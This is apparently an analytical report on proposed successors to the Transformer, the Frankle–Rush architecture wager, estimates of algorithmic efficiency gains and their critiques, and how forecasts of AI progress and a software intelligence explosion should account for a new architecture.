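| Company | Main claim or aim | What it has published | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Faster learning per token, and cheap reasoning without written-out steps | Two papers, and code for the first model | Same data, for the first model only |
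| Subquadratic | Far less computation on very long texts | Descriptions of the method and test scores | None |
| Core Automation | Better scaling than Transformers, and learning after release | Aims | None |
| Flapping Airplanes | Much more capability from much less data | Aims | None |

#### Pathway

Zuzanna Stamirowska, Pathway's chief executive, argues that Transformers are badly suited to handling time and learning from experience. She told Lorica in *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026) that the company started working on alternatives because it saw memory and context as bottlenecks. Investors valued Pathway at $500 million in August 2026 (Głowacka, *Spółka polskich naukowców wyceniona na 500 mln USD*, 2026).

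Its first design, BDH, uses linear attention, so it has a fixed-size memory like a linear RNN. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) compares BDH with Transformers based on GPT-2, a 2019 design, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. On a translation task with the same training data, an extended version of BDH matched the Transformer at every size. The paper also makes a direct claim about sample efficiency, that BDH generally "learns faster per data token".

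But the comparison matched the models by parameter count, not by compute. Every layer of BDH uses the same parameters, so a ten-layer model uses each parameter about ten times per token, much as a looped Transformer does. The extra computation could explain the faster learning. Only about 5 per cent of the entries in some of BDH's vectors are non-zero, so hardware that skipped the zeros would reduce the extra computation, but a simple implementation does not skip them. Kosowski and colleagues published their code, so another group could repeat the comparison at equal compute and with a more recent Transformer.

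Pathway's second paper, *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026), tests a model on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In each puzzle, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. BDH-CQ stores the examples in its memory and then computes the answer in repeated internal steps without writing out its reasoning. With 150 million parameters and two attempts per puzzle, it solved 29.5 per cent of the 400 public evaluation puzzles.

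Engdahl and colleagues report a cost of $0.0007 per task, which they call a record for cost efficiency. Their separate comparison of effort settings lists $0.00265 per task for the same score. Even the higher figure would be very low, but it measures the cost of running the model, not of training it. ARC's inventor designed it to test how much experience a system needs to acquire a skill. BDH-CQ's score does not by itself show sample efficiency, because the model trained on a large collection of similar puzzles, some of them private. The cost comparison is with general-purpose language models, so it does not show how a small Transformer trained on the same puzzles would do.

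Engdahl and colleagues also write that early experiments found "Transformer-like scaling laws" from 1 billion to 600 billion parameters, but show no data. If this means that the exponents are equal, any advantage over the Transformer would stay constant as models grow. Two co-authors from outside Pathway reproduced the puzzle score without access to the model's parameters. This supports the score, but as co-authors they have a stake in the result. Nobody outside Pathway can rebuild the model, because Pathway keeps its dimensions, update rules and training recipe secret.

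#### Subquadratic

Subquadratic designed its model, SubQ, for very long texts, and *Introducing SubQ* calls it the first large language model whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Falcon Mamba and xLSTM, which use no attention, already had this property. SubQ keeps a form of attention but applies it only to the tokens it selects as relevant, and the company reports almost 1,000 times less attention compute at 12 million tokens.

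That saving would be proportionally smaller on shorter texts, because the compute for full attention grows with the square of the length, while the compute for SubQ's attention grows linearly. A 1,000-fold saving at 12 million tokens would disappear at about 12,000. Beck and colleagues pretrained their models on passages of 8,192 tokens, where by this estimate SubQ's attention would save nothing. Even removing attention entirely at that length would save only about a seventh of the compute of a Transformer with a width of 4,096.

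The published scores also concern long texts. eWeek's *Subquadratic Launches SubQ, a 12M-Token AI Model for Long-Context Tasks* lists a SubQ score of 97 per cent on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 94 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the personal site jakecuth.pages.dev, Subquadratic ran its tests at 12 million tokens only once and had released neither the model's parameters nor a preprint by mid-2026. The company's website advertises "Rewriting the Scaling Laws of AI", but the accompanying graph plots the compute of an attention layer against the length of the text. A scaling law for training relates loss to parameters, data or compute. SubQ may be very useful for reading long documents, but none of this shows that it learns more from its training data.

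#### Core Automation and Flapping Airplanes

Jerry Tworek, who led work on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models, founded Core Automation in 2026. The company says it is developing architectures that scale better than Transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. By mid-2026 it had about $100 million in confirmed funding and no product, as Sacra's *Core Automation's narrow timing risk* reports. In August it was seeking up to $500 million more, according to Axios (2026).

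The founders explained their aims in an interview covered in 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026). Tworek's main complaint is that models stop learning when their developers release them. They can use new information in a prompt, but they lose it when the conversation ends. Developers can train them further, but this takes a lot of data and can damage existing abilities. Anil adds that a Transformer passes each token through a limited number of layers, so it has to write out long chains of reasoning to do more computation.

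Both founders think a successor could keep parts of the Transformer. Anil also says it must run efficiently on real hardware and do well at more than pretraining, which matches two of the eight requirements. There are no results yet to judge these aims by.

If Core Automation succeeds, a comparison of scaling exponents might miss the main benefit. A model that kept learning after release could be much more useful even if its pretraining were no more efficient. Researchers would have to measure how many examples it needs to learn a new skill and how much of its earlier ability it loses. Two Transformers could serve as baselines, one given the examples in its prompt and one fine-tuned on them.

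Flapping Airplanes has the aim closest to sample efficiency. It wants models to gain far more capability from far less training data, according to NeuronFeed's *Flapping Airplanes*. In January 2026 it announced a first funding round of $180 million at a $1.5 billion valuation, but it has kept its specific research directions secret. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but not that the company has a better architecture. A full set of comparison runs would cost only a few per cent of that funding.

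### The Frankle–Rush wager

Sasha Rush and the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle have a public bet on whether the Transformer will keep its lead. The proposition, as quoted in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, is that a "Transformer-like model" will still be the state of the art in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet for the proposition and Rush against it.

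Rush told Potts in October 2022 that he made the bet for two reasons. He was interested in S4, a recurrent alternative to attention that was doing well on some tasks. He had also prepared a talk about how Transformers had changed in five years and concluded that the core design had not changed in any important way. He wanted to believe that a small lab could still invent something radically new.

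Even then, Rush expected to lose the bet. He said companies have to plan very large training runs years ahead, so they avoid major changes even if a better architecture exists. He also expected chipmakers to build support for the Transformer into their hardware, which would make alternatives harder to explore. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

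The terms don't define "Transformer-like". When Potts asked about diffusion models, which generate output by gradually removing noise, Rush said he would have to discuss with Frankle whether one built mostly from attention layers would count. A commenter on Manifold reports that Rush counts a mixture of experts as a Transformer if its experts are Transformers. Another commenter asked about hybrids, which have since become the most important unclear case.

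More developers keep adopting hybrid models. Besides the hybrids from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Nvidia, Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists IBM's Granite models. In August, LMSYS (2026) described Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as another combination of Gated DeltaNet and attention. If such a model led most benchmarks, Frankle and Rush could each say it supported his side, Frankle because it has attention layers and Rush because it has recurrent ones.

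Whether a model counts as a Transformer can depend heavily on the definition. Under the rules of a separate prediction market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a model is a Transformer if information passes between tokens mainly through attention, including linear attention. Three quarters of the layers in Olmo Hybrid use Gated DeltaNet, so the model is entirely a Transformer if Gated DeltaNet is a kind of linear attention, and probably not one otherwise. Pathway presents its BDH as a replacement for the Transformer, but BDH would count as a Transformer under these rules because it uses linear attention.

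Forecasters favour Frankle. In April 2026 the Manifold market on the wager gave the proposition a 64 per cent chance. In November 2025, 19 forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance at 98 per cent in answer to a similar question. Uncertainty about hybrids may explain part of the difference. Frankle is very likely to win unless he and Rush agree to exclude hybrids and a hybrid leads. Whether a hybrid leads could be hard to establish, because the leading companies publish little about their architectures.

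The result will be weak evidence of whether large architectural gains remain to be found. A hybrid that needs a third less training data could still count as Transformer-like, and a completely new design could score below a Transformer trained with a hundred times as much compute despite being far more efficient.

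## How should forecasts of AI progress allow for a new architecture?

Forecasters should assume that a successor to the Transformer would bring a large gain but is unlikely to appear in any given year. The trend in efficiency doesn't guarantee one. That trend includes the Transformer's own advantage, which probably kept growing with compute long after 2017, so it overstates how fast new methods arrive. The shortest current forecasts, which expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027, rely on AI speeding up research and don't require a new architecture.

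### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods relative to a baseline. If a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, using methods four times as efficient as those of 2023, the model's effective compute is 4 × 10²⁵ operations, because a developer using 2023 methods would need that many to match it.

If training compute grows 4.1-fold per year and efficiency grows 2.8-fold, effective compute grows about 11.5-fold per year and about 200,000-fold in five years. To predict when AI will reach a milestone, a forecaster also has to estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) does this for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It estimates the requirement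 from trends in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, or in how much AI speeds up engineers.

A single number for efficiency makes sense only if the gain is the same at every scale. Distillation causes another problem, as Anson Ho explains in an essay for Epoch AI. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities and took 3 per cent of the compute to train. This apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but doesn't help developers go beyond them.

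### The eight-month trend

The best-known estimate of the efficiency trend comes from the scaling law that Ho and colleagues fitted to published language models. They assumed that a model of a given size, or a given amount of text, counts for more each year:

N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a baseline year, and a and b are the yearly rates of progress. They replaced N and D in the scaling law with N_eff and D_eff, then fitted a and b to the results. Compute is proportional to N·D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. For example, if data efficiency doubled every 10 months and parameter efficiency every 40, compute efficiency would double every 8 months.

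The preferred fit in "Algorithmic progress in language models" implies that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The paper compares about 90 versions of its formula, and the ten that predicted best gave a median of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, efficiency rose 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues give the same figure for 2012 to 2023, the full span of the data, though halving every eight months would produce that gain in less than ten years. Physical compute grew about a millionfold from 2014 to 2023, so effective compute grew by a factor of about 22 billion.

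Ho and colleagues never observed a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, between any two models in their data. They also warn that the extrapolation ignores differences between scales. In some versions of their formula, the scaling exponents changed over time. These versions predicted new results about as well as the one they preferred, so the data can't show whether better methods brought a constant gain or one that grew with compute.

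### Whitfill's criticism

The preferred formula also assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this assumption could badly distort the result, because developers choose how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

If developers with better methods also train on more text, the fit attributes improvements from the methods to the text and underestimates progress. But a developer that is already ahead may see no need for more text, in which case the fit underestimates the value of text and overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study. A true improvement of 45 per cent per year appeared as 16.5 per cent when better methods went with more text (a correlation of 0.5) and as 93 per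 cent when they went with less (−0.5).

Whitfill gives what he calls "very much a first-pass argument" that the published trend is too fast. Ho and colleagues' data exponent is about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so using the experimental value would cut the rate to about a ninth.

Dividing the rate by nine seems too large a correction. It would turn the 22,000-fold gain into a threefold one, yet Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain from the LSTM to a modern Transformer even in very small models. The exponent may also be low because Ho and colleagues' preferred formula omits irreducible loss, which makes exponents look smaller. The same omission would shrink the apparent yearly improvement, so the ratio of the two could still be roughly right.

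In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that Whitfill's objection is potentially devastating. He still thinks efficiency improves several-fold per year, because studies using different methods give central estimates of 3 to 16 times per year. His best guess, which includes post-training, is 10 times per year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Compounded over three years, that interval runs from 8 to 125,000 times, which is wide enough to support almost any forecast.

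Ho doubts that architecture could explain tenfold yearly progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. The two designs are too similar to explain a gain that large. He thinks better data and gains that grow with compute explain most of the difference.

### How one old invention can look like steady progress

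A gain that grows with compute can produce a steady upward trend even if nobody invents anything. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with 3.5 times as much compute each time. If a mixture of experts is twice as efficient as a dense Transformer at every scale, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the company's advantage over a dense Transformer stays at a factor of two, which counts as no progress in its methods.

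The result is different if the comparison is with an LSTM. With exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, the gain is proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.39 (0.093/0.067 − 1). If compute grows 3.5-fold a year, the gain grows by a factor of 3.5^0.39, or about 1.63, which matches Gundlach and colleagues' 63 per cent per year. The table starts from an arbitrary gain of 100.

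| Year | Training compute | Gain over a dense Transformer | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 163 |
| 2 | 12 | 2 | 264 |
| 3 | 43 | 2 | 430 |
| 5 | 525 | 2 | 1,140 |

Both columns are correct. In LSTM terms, effective compute grows 5.7 times per year (3.5 × 1.63). An LSTM with 5.7 times more compute would reduce its reducible loss by 11 per cent, and so would a Transformer with 3.5 times more. It would be a mistake to add the 63 per cent to the growth in compute and then read the result off the Transformer's scaling law, which already includes that gain.

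The error is obvious if compute stops growing. A forecaster who extended the LSTM trend for five more years would expect an 11-fold gain in efficiency, but the company would gain nothing because it would still be training the same model with the same compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* concludes that the eight-month trend is mostly an artefact of this kind.

A rate of zero is probably too low, even for the comparison with a dense Transformer. Tian and colleagues' formula for mixtures of experts gives a rate of 13 per cent per year in this example.

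Using figures for 2017 to 2025 from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought estimated that efficiency doubled every 13 months at a fixed 10¹⁸ operations, compared with every 7 months as compute budgets grew. The switch to the Transformer accounts for almost all of the 13-month trend. Patel and Han's experiments covered 2019 to 2025, so they left out that switch. They imply a doubling about every 18 months at a fixed 10¹⁹ operations, mostly from better data.

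### Would a limit on compute also slow algorithms?

If most gains need scale, then a shortage of chips or energy or a legal limit on training runs would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of compute. Gundlach and colleagues draw this conclusion because they attribute 88 per cent of the efficiency gain up to 2023, counted in doublings, to the Transformer and the correction to model size, and both gains grow with compute.

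This matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs. One draft international agreement, which Forethought discusses, would set the cap at 10²⁴ operations. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold per year, so after five years a run at the cap would achieve what now takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations. They therefore also want to restrict AI research. If efficiency at fixed compute improved by only 30 per cent per year, the same run would achieve what now takes 3.7 × 10²⁴, and the cap would stay effective for much longer without restrictions on research.

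The opposite policy, slowing algorithmic progress while compute grows, looks harder under the same assumption. *AI 2040*, a plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes this and would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035. Forethought expects that better algorithms would be hard to avoid discovering at that scale, because large advantages are easy to notice.

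### A software intelligence explosion

Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software so quickly that progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips. Whether this happens depends largely on the returns to research, r. If doubling cumulative research effort doubles efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

In a simple model, AI systems do all the research, and doubling their efficiency doubles the research they do per month. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 11 per cent less time than the one before. If r is 0.6, each doubling takes 59 per cent longer.

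Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, many assume that efficiency improves threefold per year. Using his guess of tenfold instead would roughly double r, because a tenfold gain contains about 2.1 times as many doublings as a threefold gain. But these estimates also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute were held constant, which would halve r and could easily prevent an explosion.

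With these numbers, the two corrections nearly cancel. Ho doesn't think the evidence settles the net effect, but he now considers an explosion less likely than before. He also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which doesn't fit the compute explanation. Better data could explain that improvement, and an AI system might be able to keep improving data on a fixed number of chips.

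The importance of scale could also make an explosion more likely. Forethought compares algorithms to pools that open one after another as compute grows. If an explosion began only after training runs had reached 10³² operations, AI researchers might find many useful methods that bring no benefit at 10²⁷. The gains from one pool would then be a poor guide to the gains from the next. This is a good reason for wider uncertainty in forecasts, but nobody yet knows whether later pools hold larger or smaller gains than earlier ones.

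### A new architecture without a textbook

AI systems might also be worse at research on an architecture they had just invented. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs written by people. A new architecture would have none of these. A few AI-written papers would not replace them, because current models need many varied examples to master an idea. So an AI system that matches human researchers on Transformers could still do worse than them on an architecture it invented.

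Companies could reduce the problem by having AI write large numbers of examples, or by improving how models learn from a few. Both take effort, which might lead some companies to avoid a promising design. Forethought expects the problem to slow an intelligence explosion but not to stop it from accelerating, since it would affect every later paradigm about equally. If each step would otherwise be shorter than the last, that remains true when every step takes 50 per cent longer. Forethought would be surprised if all the data problems together more than doubled the time an explosion takes.

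Automated research could come before a sample-efficient architecture, rather than after it as is usually assumed. AI systems that still learn inefficiently could match human researchers through speed, numbers and knowledge, and then find the better architecture themselves. It is uncertain whether they could. In the TasteVal experiments, AI systems chose experiments well but only tuned, modified or combined known methods.

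### Byrnes's case for a sudden takeoff

Byrnes expects a new paradigm to come first and to bring superintelligence abruptly. He estimates that algorithmic progress since 2018 has been low, about tenfold at most, and takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a given approach allows. If the same happened with a new paradigm, little time would pass between the first working version and one near the paradigm's limit.

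He gives two reasons why the change would be even faster than with language models. He expects the new paradigm's abilities not to depend on training data, so nobody would have to spend years collecting it. He also expects the paradigm to need very little compute to go from random starting values to human-level ability, so researchers could test many versions quickly.

The history of language models supports the first step only weakly, as Byrnes admits. The Transformer approached its best form fairly soon, but its advantage took years to develop because training budgets had to grow. If a successor were like the Transformer, its benefits would therefore arrive over several years. Byrnes's conclusion depends on the new paradigm needing little compute. He infers this from his view of the brain, and nobody has demonstrated it.

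### Do the shortest forecasts need a new architecture?

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

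Their main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

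Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. The table shows what several of their methods imply.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
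| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

None of these methods includes a new architecture as a separate step. They measure how fast AI is improving and how much it helps researchers, whatever the cause. Anthropic may have made unpublished changes to its architecture that contributed to the measured pace, but the forecasts would be the same if the whole gain came from data, reinforcement learning and better experiments.

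The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts by years without any new architecture, because it revised its views about how much AI helps with research. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full coding automation about three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up from AI before that point. In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

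In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks the group has attributed too much of the speed-up to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training runs but not in the compute for experiments. If experimental compute had grown twice as fast as its trend, then under one model this alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes each researcher seven times faster, the figure he had earlier used to explain the speed-up. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would give up 40 per cent of the team's staff to keep the newest models rather than use an older one. He calculates that this makes each researcher only about 1.3 times as fast, and progress as a whole 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

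His other objection, which is more relevant to architecture, is that automating AI research does not by itself provide data about other kinds of work. An AI that excels at AI research might still lack the examples it needs to match top lawyers or engineers. A much more sample-efficient learner would remove that obstacle, so a new architecture could matter for expert performance at all tasks even if it isn't needed to automate AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect AI researchers to overcome this obstacle quickly, but METR's report contains no evidence about it.

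People who are concerned about sample efficiency can still forecast fairly short timelines. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel, who in June described the models' huge need for data, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

### Three ways to model a successor

Most forecasts that extend the efficiency trend implicitly assume a successor to the Transformer. The trend includes the Transformer's gain, so extending it assumes that inventions of similar value will keep arriving. The effect of this assumption depends on which estimate the forecaster uses. Ho and colleagues attribute about 20 per cent of the total gain, counted in doublings, to the Transformer, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent to it. Removing the Transformer lowers Gundlach and colleagues' trend from 2.1-fold per year to about 1.23-fold.

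A forecaster can instead leave out a successor and extend only the smaller trend, or include one as a rare jump. The table compares the three choices over five years. The jump has a 5 per cent chance per year, or one such invention every twenty years on average, and brings a tenfold gain. Both numbers are only illustrations, and none of the rows includes gains from better data.

| Treatment of a successor | Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after five years |
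|---|---|---|
| Part of the trend | 2.1-fold | About 40 |
| Rare jump | 1.23-fold, plus a 5 per cent chance of a tenfold jump | 2.8 (77 per cent chance) or at least 28 (23 per cent chance) |
| Absent | 1.23-fold | 2.8 |

Treating a new architecture as a rare jump fits the history best, since one switch of architecture accounts for most of the recorded gain and most other changes were small. It also lets the forecaster say both that the most likely outcome is the same as with no successor and that there is a substantial chance of something much better. Extending the whole trend gives a smooth 40-fold gain, which is unlikely under the other two treatments.

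How a forecast allows for a new architecture matters little for 2027. If the chance of a successor is 5 per cent per year, the chance of one by the end of 2027 is also about 5 per cent, and developers would still need time to test and adopt it. If it brought a tenfold gain in compute, that would equal about a year and a half of growth in training budgets. For a forecast about 2035, the chance rises to about 36 per cent, which is too high to ignore.

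The yearly chance of a new architecture could change over time. If AI systems become able to invent architectures as well as refine them, doubling the speed of research might double the chance from 5 to 10 per cent. Larger training runs could also raise it by revealing gains that appear only at scale, while a limit on compute could lower it.

Effective compute cannot represent a new architecture whose main benefit is learning from less data. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in one occupation recording their work for four months, which would produce over 300 years of experience. If a person learns the job in a year, an AI that needs 1,000 times as much experience would not have enough, but one that needs 100 times as much would have three times what it needs. A tenfold gain in sample efficiency would determine whether AI could learn the job from those recordings, even if the new architecture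 saved no compute. Forecasts of when AI will do most kinds of work therefore need a separate estimate of how much experience AI needs to learn each kind.
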